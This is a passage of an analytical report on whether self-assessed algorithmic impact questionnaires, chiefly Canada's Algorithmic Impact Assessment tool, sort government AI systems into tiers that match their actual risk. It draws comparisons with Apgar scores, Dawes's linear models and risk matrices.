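# Do self-assessed impact questionnaires sort AI systems by actual risk?

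## What an impact tier is and what it would mean for one to work

An impact tier is one of a few ordered categories of expected harm, which determines the safeguards an AI system must have. Governments commonly assign tiers through an algorithmic impact assessment (AIA), a structured review of the harms an automated system could cause. An organisation usually carries out the review, often a questionnaire, before using the system. Canada's federal departments must complete a questionnaire called the *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, for automated administrative decisions, and their answers place each system in one of four levels. Australia and New Zealand have schemes for their own government agencies, and Vietnam's general AI law, in force since 1 March 2026, includes tiers.

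All of these schemes assume that answers on a form can separate the systems likely to do serious harm from the rest. Researchers have rarely tested this assumption.

### Why regulators sort systems, and who does the sorting

The simplest reason for tiers is a shortage of staff. The regulation scholar Julia Black, in an interview for The Regulatory Review's *Risk-Based Regulatory Regimes*, said that regulators inevitably prioritise, sometimes on sound grounds and sometimes not. Black recalled a legal services regulator that checked its inspection records and found that staff spent most of the summer visiting firms by the seaside. Sorting by risk at least makes the priorities explicit. New Zealand's officials faced the same limit when they drew up the *Algorithm charter for Aotearoa New Zealand*, a set of commitments that government agencies sign. Applying it to every business rule "would be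 impossible", they wrote, so each agency rates its algorithms and the rating determines how the charter applies.

The other reason is proportion. Black points out that a uniform rule covers things that pose no real risk and can miss things that do. The EU's lawmakers wrote in *Recital 26* of the AI Act that its rules should fit "the intensity and scope of the risks".

These two reasons can conflict. Black and Baldwin (2012), in *When risk-based regulation aims low*, drew on a project with the environmental regulators of the UK and Ireland and argued that "low risk" in practice means "low priority". The label describes how much a matter counts for the agency, which may differ from the danger to the public. A regulator may define only as many high risks as it has the resources to manage. Where riskier firms pay higher fees, an agency that needs money has a reason to place firms in higher risk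 categories. Sizing a tier to fit a budget might still be a sensible way to spend that budget, but an outsider learns little from the tier about how dangerous its systems are.

Under self-classification, the usual arrangement, the organisation that builds or uses a system assigns its tier. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* gives this task to the assistant deputy minister responsible for the program that uses the system. Australian agencies name one officer to rate the risks and another to approve the ratings, under the Digital Transformation Agency's *Guidance for the artificial intelligence impact assessment tool* (2025). Vietnamese providers must categorise their own systems before deployment, according to VietnamPlus's *AI law takes effect, anchors national governance framework*. Organisations that deploy those systems inherit the provider's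 tier but must reassess it if they materially change the system or its use, according to the law firm Tilleke & Gibbins.

The person answering the questionnaire often works for the organisation that will have to meet the extra requirements a high rating brings. Officials know this is a weakness. The Digital Transformation Agency urges officers to be "objective and honest" and to choose the higher rating when they are unsure or disagree. New South Wales has replaced what its Office for AI called "lengthy, subjective self-assessments" with a process that sets the level of oversight automatically, as iTnews reported in *NSW gov to make AI risk assessments less "subjective"*. Automation makes that last step uniform, but it doesn't correct a wrong description of the system at the start.

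### Points, trees and grids

Questionnaires turn answers into a tier in three main ways. In a points design, each answer has a score, and a system moves up a tier when its total passes a cut-off. In a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions leads to a tier. In a grid, assessors rate how likely a harm is and how severe it would be, and the cell where the two ratings meet gives the level of risk.

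Like Canada's questionnaire, the *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses a points system. Firms can use it to sort the AI agents they create for internal use into tiers. A firm scores an agent from 1 to 3 on each of twelve dimensions of risk and averages the scores. The final calculation also includes the highest single score, so that the average does not hide one grave risk.

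The EU's AI Act can be laid out as a decision tree. In artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Compliance Checker Flowchart* (2025), a company can leave the high-risk branch if, for example, its system performs only a narrow procedural task, but never if the system profiles people. The European Commission has its own Compliance Checker, which it announced in *Commission launches AI Act Service Desk and Single Information Platform*.

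The Digital Transformation Agency's *Risk assessment for use of AI*, from an earlier version of Australia's policy, uses a five-by-five grid. An almost certain harm of insignificant consequence and a rare harm of severe consequence are both rated medium. Under the current guidance, officers rate several kinds of risk in a grid and take the highest rating as the overall one. A single medium rating then requires the agency to do a full assessment, redesign the project until every risk is low, or drop it. Grids are quick to use, but according to the New Zealand Government's *Algorithm Charter for Aotearoa New Zealand Year 1 Review*, most agencies found their risk matrix relatively simplistic and of limited use in their context.

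The designs also differ in how much one wrong answer can affect the result. In a tree, it can permanently send a system down the wrong branch, while in a points total it may change nothing unless the system's score is near a cut-off.

### What a tier should match

To judge any of these designs, an evaluator needs to compare the tier it assigns with the system's actual risk. Actual risk is the probability and severity of the harm a system causes in use, counting everyone it affects.

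Questionnaires rarely measure harm directly. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021) studied impact assessment in older fields and concluded that the "impacts" on an assessment form are proxies for harms. Environmental assessors, for instance, measure pollutants in a river, while the harm is the illness of the people who drink from it. Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability* (2021) gives an AI example in which a hiring algorithm's unequal error rates for men and women are the impact, and unfair exclusion from a job is the harm. Accuracy alone is a poor proxy for harm. False matches in facial recognition have led to wrongful arrests, but the technology can also deter people from assembling freely when it works as intended.

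The phrase "counting everyone it affects" matters too, because small risks can add up. Black and Baldwin describe thousands of farms that each discharge a little effluent into a watercourse. The risk from each farm is very low, but the combined risk is huge. Harm could add up in the same way from an AI tool that many offices use for a minor task, and a form that covers one deployment at a time would not show it.

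A tier could also measure risk either before or after safeguards are applied. Black and Baldwin separate intrinsic risk, which an activity carries before anyone controls it, from net risk, which remains after controls. A tier that decides which safeguards a system needs should follow intrinsic risk, so the Digital Transformation Agency has officers rate risk before they add any new controls. But the harm that an evaluator later observes reflects net risk.

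A tier scheme is valid to the extent that systems in higher tiers carry more actual risk. It under-classifies a system when it places it in a lower tier than its actual risk warrants, and over-classifies it when it places it in a higher one. A scheme is reliable to the extent that different assessors, or the same assessor on two occasions, give a system the same tier. A scheme can be reliable without being valid. If every assessor put every system in the bottom tier, they would agree perfectly, but the tiers would not separate riskier systems from safer ones.

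Coverage is the share of systems subject to a scheme that have been assessed. Under-reporting is the failure to disclose a system, or a harm it caused, when the rules require disclosure or the public expects it. Low coverage hides systems from the scheme, but under-reporting of harm is worse for an evaluator because it can make a bad scheme look good.

### An invented example: 1,000 systems

As an invented example, suppose a government has assessed all 1,000 of its AI systems and knows which 50 cause serious harm. The top tier holds 200 systems, of which 30 are harmful. Nobody has yet added the safeguards that the tiers call for.

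| | Cause serious harm | Cause no serious harm | Total | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top tier | 30 | 170 | 200 | 15% |
| Lower tiers | 20 | 780 | 800 | 2.5% |
| All systems | 50 | 950 | 1,000 | 5% |

Even if systems in the top tier were six times as likely to cause serious harm as the others, 40% of the harmful systems could still be in lower tiers.

Two measures distinguish these statements. Sensitivity is the share of harmful systems that the top tier catches, here 30 out of 50, or 60%. Precision is the share of top-tier systems that turn out to be harmful, here 30 out of 200, or 15%. An evaluator needs both measures and the overall harm rate. Choosing 200 systems at random would be expected to catch ten of the harmful ones, for a sensitivity of 20% and a precision of 5%, so this scheme does three times as well as chance on either measure.

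Moving the cut-off usually improves one measure and worsens the other. Suppose the government lowers it and the top tier gains 200 systems, ten of them harmful. Sensitivity rises to 80% and precision falls to 10%. Statistics can't determine whether that is an improvement, because it depends on what safeguards cost and how bad the harms are.

Counting harmful systems can also mislead, because some harm many more people than others. If each of the 30 harmful systems in the top tier hurts 1,000 people and each of the 20 in lower tiers hurts 10,000, the top tier accounts for 60% of the harmful systems but only 13% of the people harmed.

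The 20 missed systems may have been classified correctly, and so may the 170 harmless ones, because risk is the probability of harm, not whether harm occurs. If every system in the lower tiers had a 2.5% chance of causing serious harm, about 20 of the 800 would do so even if the assessors had placed every one correctly. A system with a 15% chance of serious harm will probably cause none, but it may still belong in the top tier. A list of missed harms shows what the tiers failed to protect against. To show that the assessors erred, someone has to find signs of danger that they could have seen at the time.

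### Ranking, forecasting and triggering safeguards

People who say that a tier "works" may mean that it ranks systems correctly, that it predicts how often harm occurs, or that it triggers useful safeguards. The invented example shows how easily a tier can do one of these without the others.

Ranking concerns only the order of systems. If we pick one harmful and one harmless system at random and treat the lower tiers as a single group, the harmful system is in a higher tier 49% of the time, a lower tier 7% of the time, and the same tier 44% of the time. The ranking is mostly right when it separates the two systems, but with so few tiers it often doesn't separate them.

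To be useful for forecasting, tiers must also predict the rate of harm. Suppose that next year twice as many systems cause harm, 60 in the top tier and 40 below. The tiers would still be in the right order, and sensitivity would still be 60%, but anyone who had planned for a harm rate of 15% in the top tier would see a rate of 30%.

The harm prevented also depends on the top tier's safeguards. If they don't work, all 50 harmful systems go on causing harm, however well the tiers rank them, and if they work perfectly, 20 remain. With perfect safeguards, even assigning systems to the top tier at random would stop about ten. Effective safeguards can also make it harder to see that the tiers sort systems by risk. If safeguards stop 25 of the 30 harmful systems in the top tier, the harm rate there drops to 2.5%, the same as below the top tier, and an evaluator who looks only at the remaining harm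 will see no difference between the tiers.

A good ranking also doesn't settle how a regulator should use it. According to *What Does Risk-Based Regulation Mean?* (The Regulatory Review, 2019), a risk analysis doesn't determine the principle on which the regulator should act. That principle has to come from policy or ethics.

### Does a tier have to predict anything?

Many supporters of impact assessment would say that a questionnaire can work without accurately predicting harm. *A systematic review of artificial intelligence impact assessments* (Stahl, Antoniou and colleagues, 2023) examined 38 assessment schemes and held that the aim is "not so much the precise prediction" of consequences as the start of a process of reflection. On this view, a questionnaire succeeds if it makes a project team think about people it had overlooked, or stop for a month. *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic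 Impact Assessments* (Young and Kneese, 2025) even recommends treating a slower timetable as an end in itself.

A tier can also be based on duties. A government may decide that anyone who loses a benefit through an automated decision deserves reasons and an appeal, however often the system errs. The tier then records what the state owes those people, and a low harm rate would be no objection to a high tier. Some legal tiers seem closer to this than to a forecast of harm. The EU's institutions have presented no specific method for calculating risk under the AI Act, according to *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026), although the Act leaves part of the concrete assessment to providers and deployers.

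Both arguments are sound within limits, but the argument from reflection justifies the questionnaire much better than it justifies the tier. A government that wanted only reflection could have every team answer the questions without assigning tiers. Tiers exist to excuse some systems from stricter requirements, which relies on a prediction that those systems will do little harm. The tiers' names also suggest such a prediction. Canada defines its lowest level as "Little to no impact", which most readers will take as a claim about a system's actual effects.

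The argument from duties is stronger because it depends on the kind of decision, not on a guess about outcomes. Its supporters must still show reliability and coverage, since people in the same position should get the same protection, and they must show that someone can enforce the duties. Metcalf and colleagues argue that an assessment creates no accountability unless it goes before a forum with the power to demand changes, and they note that in privacy assessments the agency often acts as its own forum.

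San José, California, shows what can happen without that power. Young and Kneese describe a community assessment that ran while the city was testing cameras and software that could detect tents and lived-in vehicles. Residents feared that the city would use the system to penalise homeless people. The city dropped the riskiest elements after *The Guardian* put the pilot on its front page. The assessment was of some use, since the city moved to road safety, which residents had named as a priority during it. But this is one case, told by people from the organisation that ran the assessment, and by their own account the press had more influence.

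A scheme meant to prompt reflection or set duties most needs evidence that it changes what organisations do. In *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* (2021), Watkins, Moss and colleagues found little research on how, or whether, such assessments become effective. In 2023, Stahl and colleagues still thought it unclear whether the promised benefits follow or how to measure them.

Measurement may be more feasible than that suggests. Stahl and colleagues themselves cite a study of a parole board that introduced machine-learning forecasts gradually, which let the researcher compare cases with and without them. The researcher checked whether the forecasts changed the share of inmates released, the kinds of inmates released, and arrests after release. A government could phase in an impact questionnaire department by department and compare projects with and without it, counting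 the projects that teams redesigned or dropped, the appeals that succeeded, and the harms that followed.

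## How Canada's questionnaire turns answers into a level

Canada's questionnaire is unusually easy to inspect because federal departments must publish their results and the government publishes the software that calculates them. A project team fills in an online form. The software then adds up the risk points, lowers the total if the team reports enough safeguards, and converts the result into a level.

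The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells teams to complete the questionnaire when they start designing a system and again before they put it into use. Departments publish the second set of results, and must then review the answers on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change. Version 0.10.0 of the online form, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, had around 80 questions and a stated minimum completion time of 35 minutes.

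### Points for risk and points for safeguards

As of May 2026, 65 risk questions produce the raw impact score, which can reach 169 points.

| Area | Examples of what the questions cover | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | Public scrutiny, disadvantaged clients, legal authority | 10 | 22 |
| System | Who developed it, whether a manual alternative exists | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | Secrecy, difficulty of explaining it, use of protected characteristics | 9 | 15 |
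| Decision | The kind of decision, such as immigration or licensing | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | Effects on rights, health and income, and how long they last | 20 | 52 |
| Data | Personal information, security classification, data sources | 16 | 55 |
| Raw impact score | | 65 | 169 |

Another 41 questions produce the mitigation score, which can reach 77 points. Four of them cover consultation and are worth up to 10 points. The other 37 are worth up to 67 points and cover data quality, privacy and procedural fairness, which includes audit trails and ways for people to challenge a decision.

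Most impact questions offer a short scale. For example, a team rates the effect on people's economic interests as "little to no", "moderate", "high" or "very high", according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025), which lists the current version's questions. The team then explains its choice in writing, but only the choice earns points. The Government of Canada publishes the tool's code, and according to its documentation, each answer's label contains its points, so "item1-3" adds three points and "item2-0" adds none.

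The software then calculates the score as a percentage of the maximum. Level I runs from 0% to 25%, Level II from 26% to 50%, Level III from 51% to 75% and Level IV from 76% to 100%. These bands leave gaps between whole percentages. A score of 43, for example, is 25.4% of 169, so it belongs in Level I if the software rounds to the nearest whole percentage and in Level II if anything above 25% counts. Scores of 85 and 127 fall into the next two gaps. The Secretariat's description of the scoring gives no rounding rule, so the calculations below treat 25%, 50% and 75% as exact cut-offs.

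### What each level requires

The table lists the main safeguards for each level from the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's directive, with the cut-offs converted to points on the current scale.

| Level | Points | Expert review | Notice to clients | Final decision | Staff training | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–42 | None | None | System may decide alone | None | None |
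| II | 43–84 | At least one expert | Plain-language notice | System may decide alone | Documentation | None |
| III | 85–126 | At least one expert | Notice and published details of the system | A human | Documentation and courses | Deputy head |
| IV | 127–169 | At least two experts | Notice and published details of the system | A human | Documentation and recurring courses, with checks on completion | Treasury Board |

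The deputy head is the most senior official in a department, and the Treasury Board is a committee of cabinet ministers. At the top two levels, anyone refused a benefit or service must also receive an individual explanation, while at Level I a general published explanation is enough. Some duties apply at every level, including getting legal advice, monitoring outcomes and giving people a way to challenge decisions.

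The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed extending notice to Level I and having an assistant deputy minister approve systems at Levels I and II. It also proposed removing the option in the 2023 text to publish a system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal instead of consulting experts. The government amended the directive in June 2025, and the current rules still require more expert review and human involvement at higher levels.

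The cut-off between Levels II and III has the largest consequences. From Level III up, a human must make the final decision, and the head of the department must approve the system before it goes live. A system at a lower level can refuse someone a benefit without a human making the final decision.

### Which answers are enough for which level

Suppose a team gives the highest-scoring answer to every question about the decision and its impact, and scores nothing elsewhere. The system gets 8 + 52 = 60 points, or 36% of the maximum, which is Level II. Adding all 22 project points raises the total to 82, or 49%, which is still Level II.

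Even the 60 points would be hard to reach. The only decision question lists eight categories, and its maximum of eight points suggests that each category ticked is worth one point. If so, decisions about a commercial fishing licence and a criminal investigation would each add one point. A decision in a single category would score 53 points, or 31%, even with the most serious answer to every impact question.

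Data questions can add more points than impact questions. Full marks for data alone come to 55 points, or 33%, which is also Level II. Adding full marks for the system and algorithm brings the total to 87 points, or 51%, which is Level III without any points for the decision or its impact. Level IV requires some points for data, because all the other areas together add up to 114, 13 short of the cut-off.

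These are extreme cases. In practice, systems that score high on impact tend to score high on data too. One that helps decide asylum claims, for example, will almost certainly use sensitive personal information from several sources. Counting data also makes sense because a leak can hurt people whatever the system decides, and two of the questions in the 2025 text concern unrepresentative and biased training data, which can lead directly to wrong decisions.

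Still, no single answer can raise a system's level on its own, whereas one high rating can in Australia. A Canadian team could report a "very high" and irreversible effect on people's health, and the system would stay in Level I or II unless the team's other answers added enough points.

### The deduction for safeguards

If the mitigation score reaches 80% of its 77-point maximum, or 61.6 points, the software takes 15% off the raw impact score. Below that it takes off nothing, so a team with 62 mitigation points gets the whole deduction and a team with 61 gets none.

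A system with a raw impact score of 95, which is 56% of the maximum, falls in Level III. It stays there with 61 mitigation points, but a 62nd lowers its score to 80.75, or 48%, and moves it to Level II. That one point removes the requirements for a human to make the final decision and for the deputy head to approve the system. Such a point can be easy to get. In version 0.10.0, a team could earn one by consulting colleagues elsewhere in the federal government.

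The deduction changes a system's level only if its raw score is 43 to 49, 85 to 99 or 127 to 149. It never lowers the level by more than one, and a system with a raw score of 150 or more stays in Level IV whatever its safeguards.

A larger problem is that the deduction mixes intrinsic risk with net risk, so safeguards can lower the level that is supposed to determine which safeguards a system needs. The Secretariat says that carrying out the measures a level requires does not change the level, and that only a new assessment can. But the mitigation questions cover similar measures, and a new assessment gives credit for the answers. At the design stage, many of these questions are about plans, such as whether the team "will" set up a way for clients to challenge decisions. A system's first level can depend partly on promises, although the team has to answer again before launch.

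The raw impact score also reflects more than intrinsic risk. In version 0.10.0, a team earned two mitigation points if it had assigned responsibility for the system. In the 2025 text, the question about assigned responsibility is in the system section, which counts toward the raw impact score.

One argument for the deduction is that it gives teams a reason to build in safeguards early, and the 80% threshold is demanding. But the deduction rewards only teams that can reach the threshold. A team that raises its mitigation score from 20 to 60 gets no deduction, while one that goes from 61 to 62 gets the full amount. A deduction that grew gradually with the mitigation score would avoid this.

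### When the team doesn't know the answer

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells teams that don't know an answer to "select the lowest score option for the question", the reverse of Australia's rule. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because the team gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm, but incautious for risk questions, where the software scores an unknown risk as if it were the smallest on the list.

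The difference can be large enough to change a level. In version 0.10.0, a system that used data from several sources got four points, and one that connected to other IT systems got another four. Suppose a system scored 36 of that version's maximum 126 points, including those eight. Its score of 29% put it in Level II. If the team hadn't yet known the answers to those two questions, the system would have scored 28 points, or 22%, and been in Level I.

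The second assessment before launch should catch many of these cases, since a team will know by then what its system connects to. It will catch fewer of the cases where the team still doesn't know the answer, such as how long the effects of a wrong decision last. The 2025 text adds an "unsure" option to some questions, including the two on unrepresentative and biased training data, and teams that choose it must explain why, which at least records the uncertainty. Giving "unsure" the same points as the riskiest answer would also give teams a reason to find out.

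### The employment insurance workload model

Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* shows how the scoring works in practice for a machine-learning model for employment insurance. Staff have to recalculate a person's benefits when new information arrives, for example from an employer. They have done about 300,000 recalculations a year since 2013, and the number rose above 1.7 million during the pandemic. The model looks at old claims and predicts whether a recalculation would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. The program can then close the cases where the model predicts no change, so officers can spend their time on the rest.

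The system got a raw impact score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29, which put it in Level I.

| Area | Points | Where they came from |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 2 | Without the system, service would be late or inefficient |
| Algorithm | 0 | Not secret, not hard to explain |
| Decision | 1 | Social assistance |
| Impact | 9 | Partial automation (2); the mildest answer to seven questions (1 each) |
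| Data | 18 | Personal information (4), used in decisions about the same people (2); several data sources (4); links to other IT systems (4); four other answers (1 each) |
| Raw impact score | 30 | |

Data questions supplied 60% of the points. The impact questions supplied few, because the team chose the mildest answer on reversibility, duration and all five kinds of impact. It also answered "no" when asked whether clients were particularly vulnerable and whether the stakes were very high.

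The written reasons did not affect these points, and some hardly address the question. The team wrote that the effect on rights and freedoms would be small because the model would reduce the backlog and ease officers' workload. It gave the same explanation, word for word, for its answers on equality and privacy and on how long the effects would last. For health and for the environment, it wrote that officers could focus on the cases that need attention.

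The reason for the economic rating is more informative. According to Employment and Social Development Canada, the model correctly identifies claims with no change 90% of the time, and in the worst case it would wrongly put someone who was owed a higher benefit in the "no change" group. The team rated this loss of income, for a person who has recently been out of work, as "little to no impact". The 90% figure is ambiguous. It might mean that 90% of the claims the model marks as unchanged are unchanged, in which case one closed claim in ten would be wrong. Or it might mean that the model finds 90% of the unchanged claims, in which case the figure doesn't measure how many underpaid people the model misses.

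In the team's favor, officers check a random sample of the claims that the model predicts will stay the same, and anyone who asks about their file gets a proper recalculation. An underpayment is reversible in that sense, but this depends on people knowing that they have a reason to ask. At Level I, the department must publish a general explanation, but it doesn't have to notify them that it uses the model.

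How close the system was to Level II depends on the maximum score in version 0.10.0, which the team used. The assessment includes a question about barriers for people with disabilities, which the government added in April 2023, but lacks the questions it added in June 2025. The version between those updates had 51 risk questions and a maximum of 126 points, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat. The system's 30 points were therefore 23.8% of the maximum, compared with 17.8% of the current maximum of 169.

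Level II began at 32 points, or at 33 if the software rounded to the nearest whole percentage, so the system was two or three points short. Three of the team's answers were worth four points each, and one more like them would have raised the system to Level II. Changing three of the five impact ratings from "little to no" to "moderate" would also have done so, if each step up the impact scale adds one point. At Level II, the department would have had to consult an outside expert and notify claimants.

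The team's safeguards did not change the result. The maximum mitigation score in that version was 46, so the team needed 37 points for the deduction and had 29. One of those 29 points looks doubtful. The team earned it by saying that it used information in a closed system with no connection to any other system, but it had already reported among the risks that the model connected to other IT systems, and the software accepted both answers.

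Level I may still have been right. To check, the department would have to determine how many people the model left underpaid and by how much, and the assessment doesn't include those figures.

### How the questions have changed

The first version, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (Archived)*, used about 57 questions to produce five separate percentages, for impact on individuals and entities, impact on government institutions, data management, procedural fairness and complexity. A reader could see when a system was simple but had a large effect on people. Later versions combine the risk points from every area into one raw impact score.

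The directive launched in March 2019, and new systems had to comply from April 2020. One later version of the questionnaire had 48 risk questions and 33 mitigation questions, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* lists the two largest updates since then as those of April 2023 and June 2025. The 2023 update added questions about the reasons for automation and about people with disabilities. *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, by Bitar, Hall and Deshaies, had recommended the questions about reasons because the directive did not properly consider whether automation was justified.

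The 2025 update changed the balance of points much more.

| Area | Maximum before June 2025 | Current maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 27 | 22 |
| System | 0 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 6 | 15 |
| Decision | 7 | 8 |
| Impact | 42 | 52 |
| Data | 44 | 55 |
| Raw impact score | 126 | 169 |
| Mitigation score | 46 | 77 |

The update raised the system and algorithm areas' share of the available risk points from 5% to 19%. It lowered the share for the decision and its impact from 39% to 36%, even though it added more detailed questions about impact. One new question covers harm to people whom the system wrongly includes or overlooks, which is the risk in the employment insurance case, and another covers the proportion of clients affected. But the update also removed the most direct question about severity, whether the stakes of the decisions are very high. That question was still in the 2024 consultation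 draft, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, but not in the spring 2025 text.

The cut-offs stayed at the same percentages while the maximum grew, so raw scores from different versions aren't comparable. A score of 40 points was 32% of the maximum before June 2025, which meant Level II, but is now 24%, which means Level I. A system assessed with the new questionnaire will usually score points on the new questions too, so its level could move either way without any change in the system. Anyone who compares published assessments needs to record the version of each one and use the matching maximum.

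### Where the weights come from

The weights are public, but the Secretariat has not published its reasons for them. It says that it weights each question by the level of risk the question "introduces or mitigates", and that it developed the questionnaire from best practices and consultation. This does not explain why, in version 0.10.0, a connection to other IT systems was worth four points and partial automation of a decision was worth two. The stated reasons for the question changes proposed in the 2024 review are to fill gaps, respond to feedback and make the wording clearer. The review includes no data on which answers went with harm, and no argument for the cut-offs or the 15% deduction.

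Corriveau, then advising the Secretariat, called scoring "currently our greatest challenge" in *The Government of Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, a 2018 workshop proposal. The team had developed two scoring systems and considered neither optimal. Corriveau wanted to run as many test cases as possible through the questionnaire to see whether the results matched expectations. The World Privacy Forum (2024) reports that staff adjusted the scoring over the years.

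Designers of a new scheme should run test cases of this kind, because they can expose absurd results, such as a low level for a system that everyone involved considers dangerous. But test cases compare the formula with the judgement of the people who wrote it, so they won't reveal it if those people underestimate a kind of harm. Checking the weights against actual risk would require records of the harm that assessed systems went on to cause. Estimating 65 weights from such records would take far more systems than there are questions, so a government with few assessments would do better to start with the handful of questions that carry the most points.

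## When adding up points ranks risks correctly and when it does not

Adding up points can work even when a government has to guess the weights. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes compared ways of predicting an outcome from the same few measurements. Judges formed an overall opinion from the measurements. Regression used the weights that best fitted past outcomes. The crudest method put the measurements on a common scale and added them up with equal weights. This sum predicted outcomes better than the average judge in all five comparisons Dawes reported, and sometimes better than regression.

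### Why guessed weights often work

The table shows the correlation between predictions and outcomes in four of those comparisons, where 1 means a perfect correlation and 0 means no correlation. Two groups of judges predicted the same students' grades.

| Outcome | Average judge | Equal weights | Regression, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis, 861 patients | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
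| First-year grades, 90 students | 0.33 and 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings, 111 students | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Regression beat equal weights only on the psychiatric data, which had 78 patients for each test score. The grades data had nine students for each measure, and weights fitted to so few people predict poorly for others. Dawes's rule of thumb is that fitted weights need 15 to 20 cases per measure before they beat equal ones. By that standard, fitting weights to Canada's 65 risk questions would require 975 to 1,300 systems with known outcomes.

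Exact weights often matter little because different weightings of the same items tend to give similar totals. If X and Y are unrelated items on the same scale, the totals X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80. Weights matter more when systems that score high on one item tend to score low on the other. If the correlation between X and Y is −0.8, the two totals have a correlation of zero, so the ranking depends largely on the choice of weights.

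The method still relies on people to choose items that matter, score them on comparable scales and know which direction is riskier. Dawes thought experts were good at this but bad at combining the results. In one study he cites, doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated the overall severity. Their overall ratings did not predict how long patients survived, but a regression on the coded features did. It may therefore be better for a questionnaire to ask a team for specific facts than for its opinion of the overall impact.

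Dawes defended correlation as a test by arguing that most social choices are comparative, such as admitting the best applicants. But impact tiers have fixed cut-offs, so a form could rank every system perfectly and still put all of them in the bottom tier.

Dawes would also use a simple sum where nobody can measure the outcome. That may be better than unaided judgement, but the evidence for sums comes from cases where somebody measured it. *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (Eight to Late, 2009) makes the same point about risk scores, which organisations often use without validating them.

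### A five-item score and 28 days of deaths

The Apgar score for newborns adds up five ratings, and researchers have checked it many times. Staff give a baby 0, 1 or 2 points each for skin colour, heart rate, reflexes, muscle tone and breathing. The total guides care, much as an impact tier guides how an AI system is handled. One minute after birth, 7 to 10 points means routine care, 4 to 6 may mean help with breathing, and a lower score can require prompt treatment, according to *The determinants of 5th minute low Apgar score among newborns*.

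Casey, McIntire and Leveno (2001), in *The continuing value of the Apgar score*, compared five-minute Apgar scores with deaths in the first 28 days among 145,627 babies at one public hospital. Among babies born at term, 244 per 1,000 of those who scored 0 to 3 died, compared with 0.2 per 1,000 of those who scored 7 to 10. Among premature babies, the rates were 315 per 1,000 for scores of 0 to 3, 72 for scores of 4 to 6, and 5 for scores of 7 to 10 (Science Blog, 2001). The score also predicted death among term babies better than a laboratory test of umbilical cord blood. The risk of death was 1,460 times as high for babies who scored 0 to 3, and 180 times as high for babies with very acidic cord blood.

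The Apgar score is an easy case for addition for several reasons. The five signs usually go together, since a baby with no heartbeat won't have good breathing or muscle tone, so a high mark on one sign rarely offsets a dangerously low mark on another. The outcome is unambiguous, and hospitals learn it within a month. The gap between the bands is also so large that the score still works when used carelessly. *Trends in Apgar scores and umbilical artery pH* reports that observers often disagree on the score and that the staff who treated the baby may fill it in afterwards.

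The Apgar score predicts some outcomes well but not others. The review *The Apgar score* warns that people have used it inappropriately to predict specific neurological problems in babies born at term. An AI questionnaire that predicted privacy complaints well might likewise be useless for predicting wrongful refusals of benefits.

Even with the Apgar score, many deaths occur among the babies rated as low-risk. *Apgar score and neonatal mortality in China* covers about 6.5 million births. Nearly half the babies who scored 0 to 3 at both one and five minutes died, compared with 0.05% of those who scored 7 to 10 both times. But the high-scoring group was so large that it accounted for 3,318 of about 7,500 deaths, or 44%.

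### Harm multiplies

The expected harm from one kind of error is its probability times its severity times the number of people exposed. Adding these three factors instead of multiplying them can rank systems in the wrong order.

Suppose a form gives one point for each percentage point of a system's error rate, one for each $1,000 that an error costs someone, and one for every 10,000 people the system handles. System A makes errors in 5% of cases, at a cost of $5,000 each, and handles 50,000 people. It gets 15 points, and its expected harm is $12.5 million. System B makes errors in 10% of cases, at a cost of $10,000 each, and handles 1,000 people. It gets 20.1 points, and its expected harm is $1 million. B ranks higher because the points it gains for its error rate and cost per error exceed the points it loses for handling fewer people.

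Adding points ranks risks correctly if each point stands for a fixed multiple rather than a fixed amount. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so a form that gave one point for every tenfold increase in each factor would put A about 1.1 points ahead of B. Carmakers do something similar under the safety standard ISO 26262, where engineers rank a hazard's severity, how often drivers meet the situation, and how hard it is to control. Krisper (2021) explains in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* that these scales are logarithmic and that the engineers add the ranks.

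This works for one harm at a time. If a system can both leak medical records and wrongly refuse benefits, the two expected harms add up, so the correct total is a sum of products. A long questionnaire that combines every answer into one total follows neither rule. Low scores on data questions then offset high scores on injury questions, so a Canadian system with the most serious answers on impact can stay in Level II.

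### When a grid does worse than a coin toss

A risk matrix, the grid of probability and severity that Australia uses, combines the right two factors but can still put risks in the wrong order, as Tony Cox showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008).

Suppose a grid has scales for probability and severity that run from 0 to 1, each divided at 0.5. A risk is rated low if it is low on both scales, medium if it is high on one, and high if it is high on both. A system with a probability of 0.49 and a severity of 0.49 has a risk of 0.24 (probability times severity) and is rated low. A system with a probability of 0.51 and a severity of 0.05 has a risk of 0.03 and is rated medium. The smaller risk gets the higher tier because the grid divides each scale before combining them, so severities of 0.05 and 0.49 count the same. If assessors multiplied the scores first and then divided the results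 into tiers, the order would be right.

How often this happens depends on the mix of systems. If probability and severity are independent and spread evenly from 0 to 1, this grid reverses a low and a medium risk 17% of the time. That may be tolerable. But suppose that severe harms are rare and common ones mild, so that probability and severity always add up to 0.75:

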